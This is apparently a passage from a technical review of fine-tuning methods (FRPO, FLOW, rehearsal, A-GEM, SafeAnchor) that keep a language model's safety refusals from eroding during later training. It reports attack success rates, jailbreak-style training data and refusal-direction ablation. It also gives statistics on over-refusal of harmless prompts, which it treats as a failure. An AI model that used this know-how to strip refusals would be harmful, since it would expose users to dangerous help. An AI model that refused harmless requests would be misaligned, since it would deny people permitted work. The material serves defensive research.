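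Other risk-averse methods use a cut-off. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses to each prompt. If that fraction were a tenth, a 1% failure rate would lower the objective from 1 to 0.9.

FRPO's derivation gives a reason for the weighting, but it doesn't guarantee that refusals will last through realistic fine-tuning. In the large-λ approximation, the best λ is the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ), where ρ is how far the model is allowed to shift. Sabbaghi and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 0.05 at the end of safety training, so a λ of 0.2 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.03 for a whole response, while many of their fine-tuning runs moved the model by up to 0.3 per token. They therefore chose λ by experiment, trying values from 0.05 to 5 and comparing safety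 rewards after fine-tuning.

### When every response succeeds

FRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, as GRPO does, and computes each response's advantage, A, as its reward minus the group's average reward. Sabbaghi and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation in either method. FRPO then gives each response a weight w = e^(−A/λ). When λ is 0.2, a response 0.1 below the average gets about 2.7 times the weight of one 0.1 above it.

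The update pushes each response's probability up or down in proportion to

λ · (1 − w/w̄),

where w̄ is the group's average weight. A bad response has an above-average weight, so the push on it is negative.

If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, every advantage is 0 and every weight is 1, so the push is zero. Only the KL penalty acts on that prompt, as in GRPO. The 1 in the formula is a baseline. Without it, every response would get a negative push, even if all eight in a group were good refusals. When Sabbaghi and colleagues removed the baseline, the model collapsed into random text.

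The next table compares how strongly the two methods push on different groups of eight responses, again with rewards of 0 and 1 and λ at 0.2. Each figure is the sum of the absolute pushes in a group, relative to the sum for an evenly split group under the same method.

| Harmful answers in the group | GRPO | FRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

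FRPO shifts training towards prompts that the model nearly always handles, but only when a response fails, and away from prompts that the model mostly fails. It gives no extra reward for a refusal that never fails, so its benefit must come from removing rare bad responses.

The real safety rewards were graded, so a group of eight refusals could still get a small push. If half scored 0.97 and half 0.99, the total push under FRPO would be about 5% of the push on an evenly split group.

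If a model fails 1% of the time, most groups of eight responses contain only refusals, so the model looks perfectly robust. Estimates of FRPO's objective would average about 0.95, but the true value is 0.82. Sabbaghi and colleagues reduce this bias with the jackknife, a statistical correction that recalculates the estimate with each response left out in turn. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses the shortage of failures more directly, with a method that samples low-reward outputs more often than the model normally does.

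The jackknife made no visible difference to rewards during safety training. But after later fine-tuning, the model trained without it became more harmful than the one trained with it.

### Refusals after later training

Sabbaghi and colleagues tested FRPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has few built-in refusals, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has somewhat more. They trained copies of each with GRPO and with FRPO on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones that look alarming. They rewarded safety on the harmful prompts and, to discourage over-refusal, helpfulness on the harmless ones. They adjusted the KL penalty so that every copy ended with a divergence of about 0.1 per token from its starting point.

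The copies were well matched before the later fine-tuning. The GRPO copy had a negligibly higher safety reward, and the FRPO copy had slightly higher rewards on the harmless prompts. Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute FRPO's advantage on harmless prompts to the same weighting, since an unnecessary refusal is a very bad response compared with the rest of its group when the others are helpful.

They then fine-tuned the copies in three ways and averaged the results over three runs. They measured the refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and used StrongREJECT to score how harmful the answers were. The paper plots the refusal rates as curves without giving the numbers, so it is better evidence for how the methods rank than for the exact size of the benefit.

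The first test of later training was one pass through Alpaca's everyday instructions at a low learning rate. GRPO had the highest safety reward while the models had changed only a little, as expected of a method that maximises the current model's average reward, but it fell behind as they changed more. By the end, a λ of 0.2 had preserved the reward best in both models, with a larger gap for Qwen. Lowering λ below 0.2 made the results worse.

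Models trained with FRPO also kept higher refusal rates than several models with other safety training, including Llama-3.1-8B and a Llama model trained to resist harmful fine-tuning. The latter also resisted harmless fine-tuning, and its loss on Alpaca jumped at first. The FRPO model fitted Alpaca about as well as the GRPO model.

Sabbaghi and colleagues chose λ on Alpaca, so their results on school mathematics are a fairer test. They kept λ at 0.2 and trained the models on written solutions from GSM8K. FRPO again preserved more refusals, this time with a larger gap for Mistral, but it only slowed the loss of safety.

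The scores for Mistral suggest that FRPO did not preserve refusals merely by making the model learn less mathematics.

| Test | GRPO, before | GRPO, after | FRPO, before | FRPO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 48.4 | 55.5 | 48.7 | 56.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.9 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 54.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 34.4 | 38.0 | 36.6 | 37.0 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 32.3 | 24.4 | 31.1 | 24.4 |

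The GRPO model gained 7.1 points on the new task and the FRPO model gained 7.5. Models with similar gains can forget very different amounts when the learning rate and batch size differ, as in the runs by Joshi and colleagues. These two models had the same fine-tuning and differed only in their earlier safety training, so that training is the likely cause of the difference in forgetting.

The divergence limit of 0.3 per token also has some experimental support. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned five safety-trained models on GSM8K with up to twelve combinations of learning rate, length of training and use of LoRA. Most combinations stayed within the limit, and helpfulness dropped sharply at around the same point in every model. A customer who fine-tuned a model well past the limit would probably make it less useful as well as weaken its refusals.

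The third later task was reinforcement learning for helpfulness on 15,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Responses became longer, and harmful answers became more detailed in every model. A smaller λ preserved more safety but made the models slightly less helpful. These runs are weaker evidence of durability because the safer models also learned somewhat less of the new task.

When Sabbaghi and colleagues relaxed the KL penalty during FRPO's safety training, the model moved further from its starting point and then kept more of its safety reward during later fine-tuning. This held only while the extra movement left helpfulness and the variety of responses intact. The result bears on the view that fading protects a model by sparing it unnecessary drift, because within that range, staying closer to the starting model during safety training made safety less durable.

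### The same weighting in mathematics

In the mathematics experiment, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, raising accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems from 56.6% to about 73% with either method. They then trained each copy on 25,000 coding examples.

| Mathematics training | Maths before coding | Maths after | Coding after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
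| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| FRPO, λ = 4 | 73.2% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, λ = 1 | 73.0% | 63.1% | 62.0% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4% | 53.6% | 61.8% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.2 | 73.4% | 59.3% | 61.7% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

Training on coding with GRPO left the model worse at mathematics than it had been before any of this training. The best FRPO model kept about half of its earlier gain in mathematics and learned to code just as well. The best λ was ten times its value in safety training, which fits the theory because the standard deviation of the rewards was also about ten times as large.

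The size of the benefit is less certain than the 22-point gap suggests. At λ = 4, FRPO changes the pushes in a group with one right or one wrong answer out of eight by less than a tenth, and it would be surprising if such a small change always preserved 19 points. The figures average three runs of the coding stage, so they don't show how much durability varies between repeated runs of the mathematics stage. The pattern is still unlikely to be chance, because if the weighting made no difference, GRPO and the FRPO setting closest to it would have the two lowest of the eight scores only one time in 28.

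### Favouring the easy examples

Another method reduces forgetting with what looks like the opposite weighting. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues, 2025) introduces FLOW, which is designed for fine-tuning a released model without access to its original training data. FLOW gives each new example a weight of e^(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the released model's loss on that example and τ is the median loss. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with twice the median loss gets 0.14. The weights stay fixed throughout fine-tuning.

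They fine-tuned two small models on 395,000 mathematics examples and tested what each model had learned and what it had kept.

| Model and test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | FLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, school maths | 24.5% | 63.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, coding | 28.4% | 16.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, general knowledge | 49.6% | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, school maths | 26.0% | 67.0% | 65.6% |
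| Llama 3.2 3B, coding | 38.0% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, general knowledge | 54.3% | 45.3% | 51.9% |

FLOW prevented most of the forgetting, with a small loss on the new task. The loss was larger with an image classifier. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the classifier's accuracy on the original images from 79.0% to 36.9%, while FLOW reduced it to 76.1%. Average accuracy on six new datasets was 91.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 86.3% with FLOW.

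Sanyal and colleagues contrast FLOW with distributionally robust optimization, a family of methods that give hard examples more weight. One such method uses weights of e^(ℓ/τ), which they argue "would be very conducive to forgetting". FRPO is derived from the same family, so their warning appears to contradict its results.

FLOW gives little support for extra training on examples the model already gets right, because it works mainly by reducing the influence of hard ones. Suppose each new example is a single token and the median loss is 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The table shows gradients at the start of fine-tuning.

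| Probability of the right token | Ordinary gradient | FLOW's weight | Weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The easy example still contributes almost nothing. FLOW has cut the hard example's gradient by 96%, so training changes the model less. This is consistent with Sanyal and colleagues' theory for a linear model, where FLOW nearly stalls training along a direction close to the line from the old solution to the new one, which keeps the model between the two.

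This works less well when the new task is to learn things the model doesn't know. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about 200 invented authors. The change on old tests is an average over four tests of common sense, knowledge and following instructions.

| Model and method | New facts | Change on old tests |
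|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, FLOW | 77.5% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, FLOW | 76.0% | −12.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, FINCH | 84.3% | −1.2 |

FLOW learned fewer facts with both models and also forgot more with Llama. Prashant and colleagues' own method, FINCH, leaves the examples' weights unchanged and sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the recent loss. They prove that the forgetting in one small step is at most roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the batch's loss. This is only an upper limit, but the results suggest that hard examples need not cause much forgetting if the steps they produce are small.

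### Why the two results are compatible

FRPO and FLOW act at different stages, on different things, to preserve different behaviour.

| | FRPO | FLOW |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | During safety training | During later fine-tuning |
| What it weights | The model's own responses to one prompt | Written examples across the new dataset |
| What gets more weight | Responses with low rewards | Examples the model already predicts well |
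| What it preserves | The behaviour that training is teaching | Abilities from before the training |

Sanyal and colleagues' warning concerns the abilities a model had before the current training, but it could also apply to FRPO, since stronger training on bad responses might damage general abilities during the safety stage. Sabbaghi and colleagues limited that risk by holding the divergence at the same level for both methods. The two Mistral models scored about the same on general knowledge before later fine-tuning, so the heavier weight on bad responses did no visible harm to it.

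Each weighting would probably do harm at the other stage. A customer who gave the hardest programming exercises the most weight would change the model more and probably make it forget more. In safety training, FLOW's weights would give the least weight to the harmful requests that the model still answered.

A developer can use FRPO and a customer can then use FLOW on the resulting model, but only FRPO works without the customer's cooperation.

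It is also unclear whether FLOW would protect refusals, because its tests covered common sense, knowledge and coding. An example can be easy for the model and still damage safety. *Follow the Gradient* lists direct answers as one possible source of harm in data that looks harmless. If a chat model already predicts such answers well, FLOW would give them nearly full weight.

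## What rehearsing safety examples restores

FRPO slows the loss of refusals, but a harmless dataset still contains nothing that could restore them once they weaken. Rehearsal puts safety examples back into the later training, so only the people who run that training can do it. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can rehearse safety examples every time, but it can't make people who download a model do the same.

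### The procedure

Rehearsal involves three choices:

1. Choose a buffer of safety examples. They can come from the original safety data, a public dataset or the model itself. Trainers often add harmless requests with helpful answers to limit over-refusal.
2. Decide when to use it. The examples can make up a fixed share of the training data, or stay out until a test detects damage.
3. Choose the loss on the buffer, which determines how strongly the model trains on a refusal it already gives.

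Ruellan and Benavides-Prado studied the third choice with the loss

L = CE(task) + β · CE(buffer) + α · MSE(buffer).

CE is cross-entropy, the usual −log p loss on written responses. MSE is the logit distillation loss, the average squared difference between the raw scores (logits) of the model in training and those of the starting model. Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gives four conditions: no rehearsal, supervised rehearsal, logit distillation, and both together.

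The distillation term starts at zero because the model in training begins as a copy of the model it has to match. Its gradient grows in proportion to how far the model's scores drift from the original's, so it acts almost purely to correct drift. Supervised rehearsal compares the model with a written text, so it can produce a large gradient even when the model already refuses in different words.

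### Three tasks in sequence

In the sequential study, each model made three passes over each of the coding, German-summary and science datasets. For the rehearsal conditions, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado shuffled the same 500 safety examples into every task's data, so the model saw each example nine times in all.

Without rehearsal, the final attack success rate across the six task orders averaged 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. Training on science questions raised Llama's rate by 4.6 points when they came first, but by an average of 17.3 points when they came last. The same training seems to have weakened refusals more when earlier tasks had already weakened them.

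They ran all four conditions on three of the six orders. The table shows average results at the end of the sequence. OR-Bench-Hard and XSTest are sets of harmless prompts that look alarming.

| Model and condition | Attack success | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| No rehearsal | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Supervised | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
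| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama, before | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| No rehearsal | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Supervised | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Supervised rehearsal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Llama already refused most of those prompts, so its added refusals appeared mainly on XSTest, where refusals rose fivefold. Distillation kept both models close to their starting behaviour. Llama still had a low attack success rate and a high over-refusal rate, and Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

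Rehearsal did not stop the models from learning the new tasks. Mistral's final code score, for example, was between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four conditions. The rehearsal runs took more training steps, but training the models without rehearsal for the same number of steps slightly raised their attack success rates, to 71.2% for Mistral and 41.7% for Llama.

Results were similar for Gemma-2-9B, tested in one task order. Its attack success rate started at 2.1% and ended at 15.4% without rehearsal, 1.2% with supervised rehearsal and 2.1% with distillation.

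The distillation results are good evidence that a training signal can fade on examples the model already gets right and still protect them, provided the examples stay in the data. In the one-variable model, distillation behaves like the squared loss with its target set at the starting margin, so the refusal's margin settles just below where it began. DPO's weight gives less protection at large margins. If a refusal's scaled margin fell from 10 to 5, its weight would still be below 0.01, whereas distillation would respond to the drift long before the refusal was in danger.

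### Whether the rehearsed refusals were satisfied

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado built the buffer from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. They kept only the harmful prompts that the starting model already refused and the harmless ones it already answered. Training Mistral on these refusals made it refuse many other requests that it used to answer, so supervised rehearsal went well beyond restoring what later training had damaged.

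Although the model already behaved correctly on these examples, its supervised loss on them was not zero, because it trained on the refusals written in WildJailbreak rather than its own. A model that usually refuses in one short sentence would give a low probability to someone else's longer refusal, so the gradient could still be large. The study shows the benefits and drawbacks of more training on requests the model already refuses, but it does not isolate the effect of keeping the gradient strong on refusals the model would already write.

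The choice of buffer may also have worsened over-refusal. Its 350 harmful requests were direct, while its 150 harmless ones came from a part of WildJailbreak that imitates jailbreaks, which use elaborate wording to get around a model's safeguards. A model could fit this data by refusing plainly worded requests that sound alarming and answering elaborately worded ones. Both over-refusal tests use mostly plain requests, so this shortcut would raise refusal rates on both.

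Including more harmless examples reduced over-refusal somewhat. On Mistral, with both rehearsal losses on, splitting the buffer evenly between harmful and harmless requests lowered refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 58.8% to 48.0% in one task order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in another. Attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8% in the first order and from 6.7% to 7.9% in the second. The harmless requests were of the same kind as before, so this did not test whether plain ones would work better.

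Supervised rehearsal also changed how the models refused. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado extracted the main refusal direction from each model's internal activity, then removed it while the model answered 60 harmful prompts. In Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised rehearsal. The refusals after rehearsal might be harder to disrupt, or they might depend on a different direction or layer that the test missed. The researchers did not fine-tune the models again without rehearsal, which would have shown whether these refusals last longer.

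### Rehearsing the model's own answers

Developers rarely publish their safety data, so a customer who wants to rehearse usually needs a substitute. *GR-SAP* (March 2026) gets the model to generate one:

1. A prompt tells the model that it once refused a request about a certain topic, and asks it to repeat the request. The trainer starts the model's reply and lets it fill in the request. The method does this 512 times for each of 38 topics, such as weapons and fraud.
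2. Filters remove garbled requests, near-duplicates and requests that have little to do with the topic.
3. The model answers the remaining requests, and a classifier flags unsafe answers.
4. For each flagged answer, the model sees the request again with an instruction to refuse it. The new refusal replaces the unsafe answer.
5. The finished examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data. Where there are enough corrected failures, they supply half of these examples, and answers that were already safe supply the rest.

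The next table shows the average share of harmful responses on four safety tests. Except for those of the starting models, the figures are averages over five separate fine-tuning tasks in mathematics, common sense and medicine. BeaverTails and Aegis are public safety datasets, from which the researchers removed examples labelled unsafe.

| Model | Before | No rehearsal | BeaverTails | Aegis | Regenerated data |
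|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.60% | 0.95% | 14.01% | 2.53% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73% | 6.28% | 31.60% | 3.62% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.39% | 16.41% | 42.21% | 11.78% | 10.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.25% | 45.54% | 43.42% | 12.81% | 13.68% |

Rehearsing regenerated data left all four models safer than they were before fine-tuning, but rehearsing BeaverTails left three of them much less safe than fine-tuning with no safety examples. The choice of examples therefore matters, and rehearsing a dataset labelled as safety data may not help.

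OLMo 2 is the only one of these models whose original safety data is public. Rehearsing that data gave a harmful response rate of 0.60%, the same as before fine-tuning, so the regenerated examples worked at least as well as the originals.

A further experiment comes closer to rehearsing examples the model already gets right. The researchers discarded the model's unsafe answers instead of correcting them, and rehearsed only the safe ones. The model had written these itself, so the supervised loss on them was probably small from the start. Llama's harmful response rate was 4.99% with this rehearsal, compared with 6.28% without rehearsal and 3.73% before fine-tuning. This prevented about half of the increase, though nearly three-quarters of the benefit came from a single task, school mathematics.

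Adding the corrected failures lowered the rate to 0.58%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from teaching the model to refuse requests it used to answer. This also helps explain why practising satisfied refusals did so much more for Mistral in the sequential study, where the wording came from outside the model. But the two experiments used different tests and training settings, so other differences could have contributed.

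More rehearsal sometimes made safety worse. Raising the share of regenerated examples from 10% to 30% increased Llama's harmful responses on one test from 0.86% to 8.07% after mathematics training. *GR-SAP* suggests that too much added data blurs the model's safety boundaries. Alternatively, the larger buffer may have run short of corrected failures, which came from fewer than 10% of the generated requests, and so included more answers that were already safe.

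The researchers did not measure over-refusal, which is a serious gap for this method. One of their examples of an unsafe answer is Llama agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would consider that request reasonable, but correcting the answer teaches the model to refuse it.

### A faster-fading loss with a buffer

Li and colleagues came closest to testing attenuation itself with LifeAlign, which combines rehearsal with a focalized loss that fades faster than DPO's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six preference datasets in turn, two of them about safety. For each dataset, they ran supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, mixing in stored pairs from earlier datasets.

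LifeAlign also has a memory module that adjusts the weights after each task. It discards the smaller components of the task's weight change, then halves the part that overlaps with changes from earlier tasks. Li and colleagues tested the loss and the module separately, using a language model to score the answers. The third column shows the average change in score on earlier tasks, measured from the end of training on each task to the end of the sequence.

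| Loss | Memory module | Change on earlier tasks | Final average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | −7.02 | 49.11 |
| Focalized | No | −4.47 | 51.83 |
| DPO | Yes | −0.01 | 55.63 |
| Focalized | Yes | +1.31 | 57.42 |

On its own, the focalized loss reduced forgetting by about a third, while the memory module removed nearly all of it. The paper does not report variation between runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller effect is.

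They did not test the loss without a buffer. The first row almost certainly includes one, because its final score of 49.11 matches that of their ordinary rehearsal baseline, while training on the tasks in sequence without rehearsal scored 39.72. The experiment therefore compares two rates of fading on rehearsed pairs and cannot show what the loss would do once those pairs were gone.

The result still goes against a simple reading of the one-variable model, in which the focalized loss holds a refusal at a lower margin than DPO does. One explanation is that the focalized loss also applies to the new task's pairs, which start with about 60% of DPO's gradient and lose it sooner. They therefore put less pressure on older behaviour, which could outweigh the weaker hold on each rehearsed pair.

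Safety scores are available only for the complete LifeAlign method. At the end of the sequence, LifeAlign scored 54.4 on Anthropic's harmlessness data, compared with 47.9 for ordinary rehearsal, and 64.7 on Safe-RLHF data, compared with 47.0. A method that restricts changes to important weights scored higher than LifeAlign on the first dataset (61.8) but lower on the second (41.6). When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mistral, LifeAlign led ordinary rehearsal by only 1.6 points on the first dataset and tied with it on the second. With Llama, it led by about 7 points on both.

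Under the scoring instructions, harmful help and refusals of harmless requests both get the lowest mark, and a detailed refusal scores higher than a plain one. A higher score could therefore come from fewer harmful answers, less over-refusal or more detailed refusals, so these scores are not attack success rates.

### Acting only when something slips

Other methods use stored safety examples only when there is a sign of trouble. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested one called A-GEM, which checks for trouble at every training step. It computes the new task's gradient, g, and the average gradient of the stored safety examples, s. If g·s is negative, a step on the new task would raise the safety loss, so the method replaces g with

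g − (g·s / |s|²) · s.

This removes the part of the step that conflicts with the safety examples. Because the formula divides by |s|², the result depends on the safety gradient's direction, not its length. A refusal with a tiny gradient can therefore still block a harmful step completely. In this sense, A-GEM avoids attenuation without further training on the refusals. However, a very small gradient may point in an unreliable direction.

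Alssum and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on one of three tasks. They stored safety examples equal to 5% of the task data. In some runs, they also replaced a tenth of the task data with harmful requests and harmful answers. The table shows attack success rates.

| Later data | Method | School maths | Film-review sentiment | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
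| Harmless | Logit distillation | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Harmless | A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| One-tenth harmful | Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| One-tenth harmful | Logit distillation | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| One-tenth harmful | A-GEM | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% |

On harmless data, A-GEM protected refusals about as well as distillation, with similar scores on the new tasks. It did worse than distillation when the data contained harmful answers. A-GEM can stop a training step from weakening the stored refusals, at least when the step is small, but it doesn't strengthen refusals that have already weakened. Distillation does, and it corrects more strongly as the model drifts further.

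That growing pull may be why distillation needed so few examples. When a tenth of the data was harmful, cutting the buffer from 250 safety examples to 50 raised attack success on the maths task only from 2.3% to 3.5%. In the one-variable model, DPO can't preserve a refusal if its share of training is too small, because its weight never exceeds 1. Distillation has no such limit, so with a smaller buffer the model drifts further but still stops eventually.

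In the runs with harmful data, models trained with distillation also refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless prompts, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues did not report the rate before fine-tuning, so distillation may have preserved these refusals rather than caused them. They did not measure over-refusal for A-GEM.

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) checks for damage once per task instead of at every step. It finds the directions in the LoRA weights that matter most for safety and removes most of each update's component along them. It also penalises changes in the model's outputs on 500 safety examples. After each task, the model answers 200 harmful prompts. If its refusal rate has fallen below 95% of the starting rate, the method trains it for 200 steps on a mixture of the safety examples and the current task.

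Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on medicine, law and coding in turn, and the sequence was run with five random seeds. The safety score below averages refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias.

| Method | Safety score | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| 10% BeaverTails in every task | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| Restricted updates | 82.4 | 60.8 |
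| Adding the output penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Adding triggered rehearsal | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Triggered rehearsal added 1.5 points to a score that the rest of the method had already raised by 40. It ran after only 3 of the 15 tasks and raised safety by 2 to 3 points each time. Guo and colleagues did not test it without the other protections, but on its own it would probably have to run after every task and repair far more damage.

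The reported scores also raise doubts about the trigger. Guo and colleagues give 86.8 as the threshold for repair, calculated from the overall safety score, not the refusal rate. After coding, only two of the five runs fell below it, and repairs raised those two to an average of 89.0. If the final average of 85.2 across all five runs used the same measurement, the other three would have averaged 82.7, low enough to trigger repairs they did not get. The trigger must therefore have used a different measurement, which missed some loss of safety that the final tests detected.

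### Constant, attenuated and triggered rehearsal

No study has compared all three approaches using the same model and buffer, so the table combines results from separate experiments.

| Approach | Protection | Over-refusal | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, supervised (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado) | Attack success about 1% | Mistral: 13.0% to 66.4% | 10% more training steps |
| Attenuated, distillation (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado) | Close to the starting model | Mistral: 13.0% to 18.1% | 10% more steps, plus stored scores |
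| Attenuated, focalized loss (Li and colleagues) | About a third less forgetting than DPO | Not measured separately | Similar to constant rehearsal |
| Triggered at each step (Alssum and colleagues) | Attack success 0.4% to 1.6% on harmless data | Not measured | A safety gradient at every step |
| Triggered after each task (Guo and colleagues) | 1.5 points on top of other protections | Not measured | About 6 minutes per 2.5-hour task |

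The starting model largely determines whether constant or attenuated rehearsal is better. If the model already refuses harmful requests and few others, distillation can preserve that behaviour. But if it still answers many harmful requests, distillation will preserve those answers too, so the developer needs supervised refusals, along with enough ordinary harmless requests to limit over-refusal.

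Attenuation saves little computation, because the model has to process each example before the loss can determine the example's weight. Distillation also takes storage. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so saving a score for every vocabulary token at each position in 500 responses of 200 tokens would take about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per score.

A trigger that checks after each task saves the most training, but it can only respond to failures that its test detects. The test checks only for too few refusals, so it would not detect a repair that caused over-refusal. With 200 prompts, it can also miss a narrow failure. A model that starts by refusing 183 of them can lose nine of those refusals and still keep just over 95%, the threshold for a repair. It could therefore stop refusing any requests on a topic with nine test prompts without triggering a repair.
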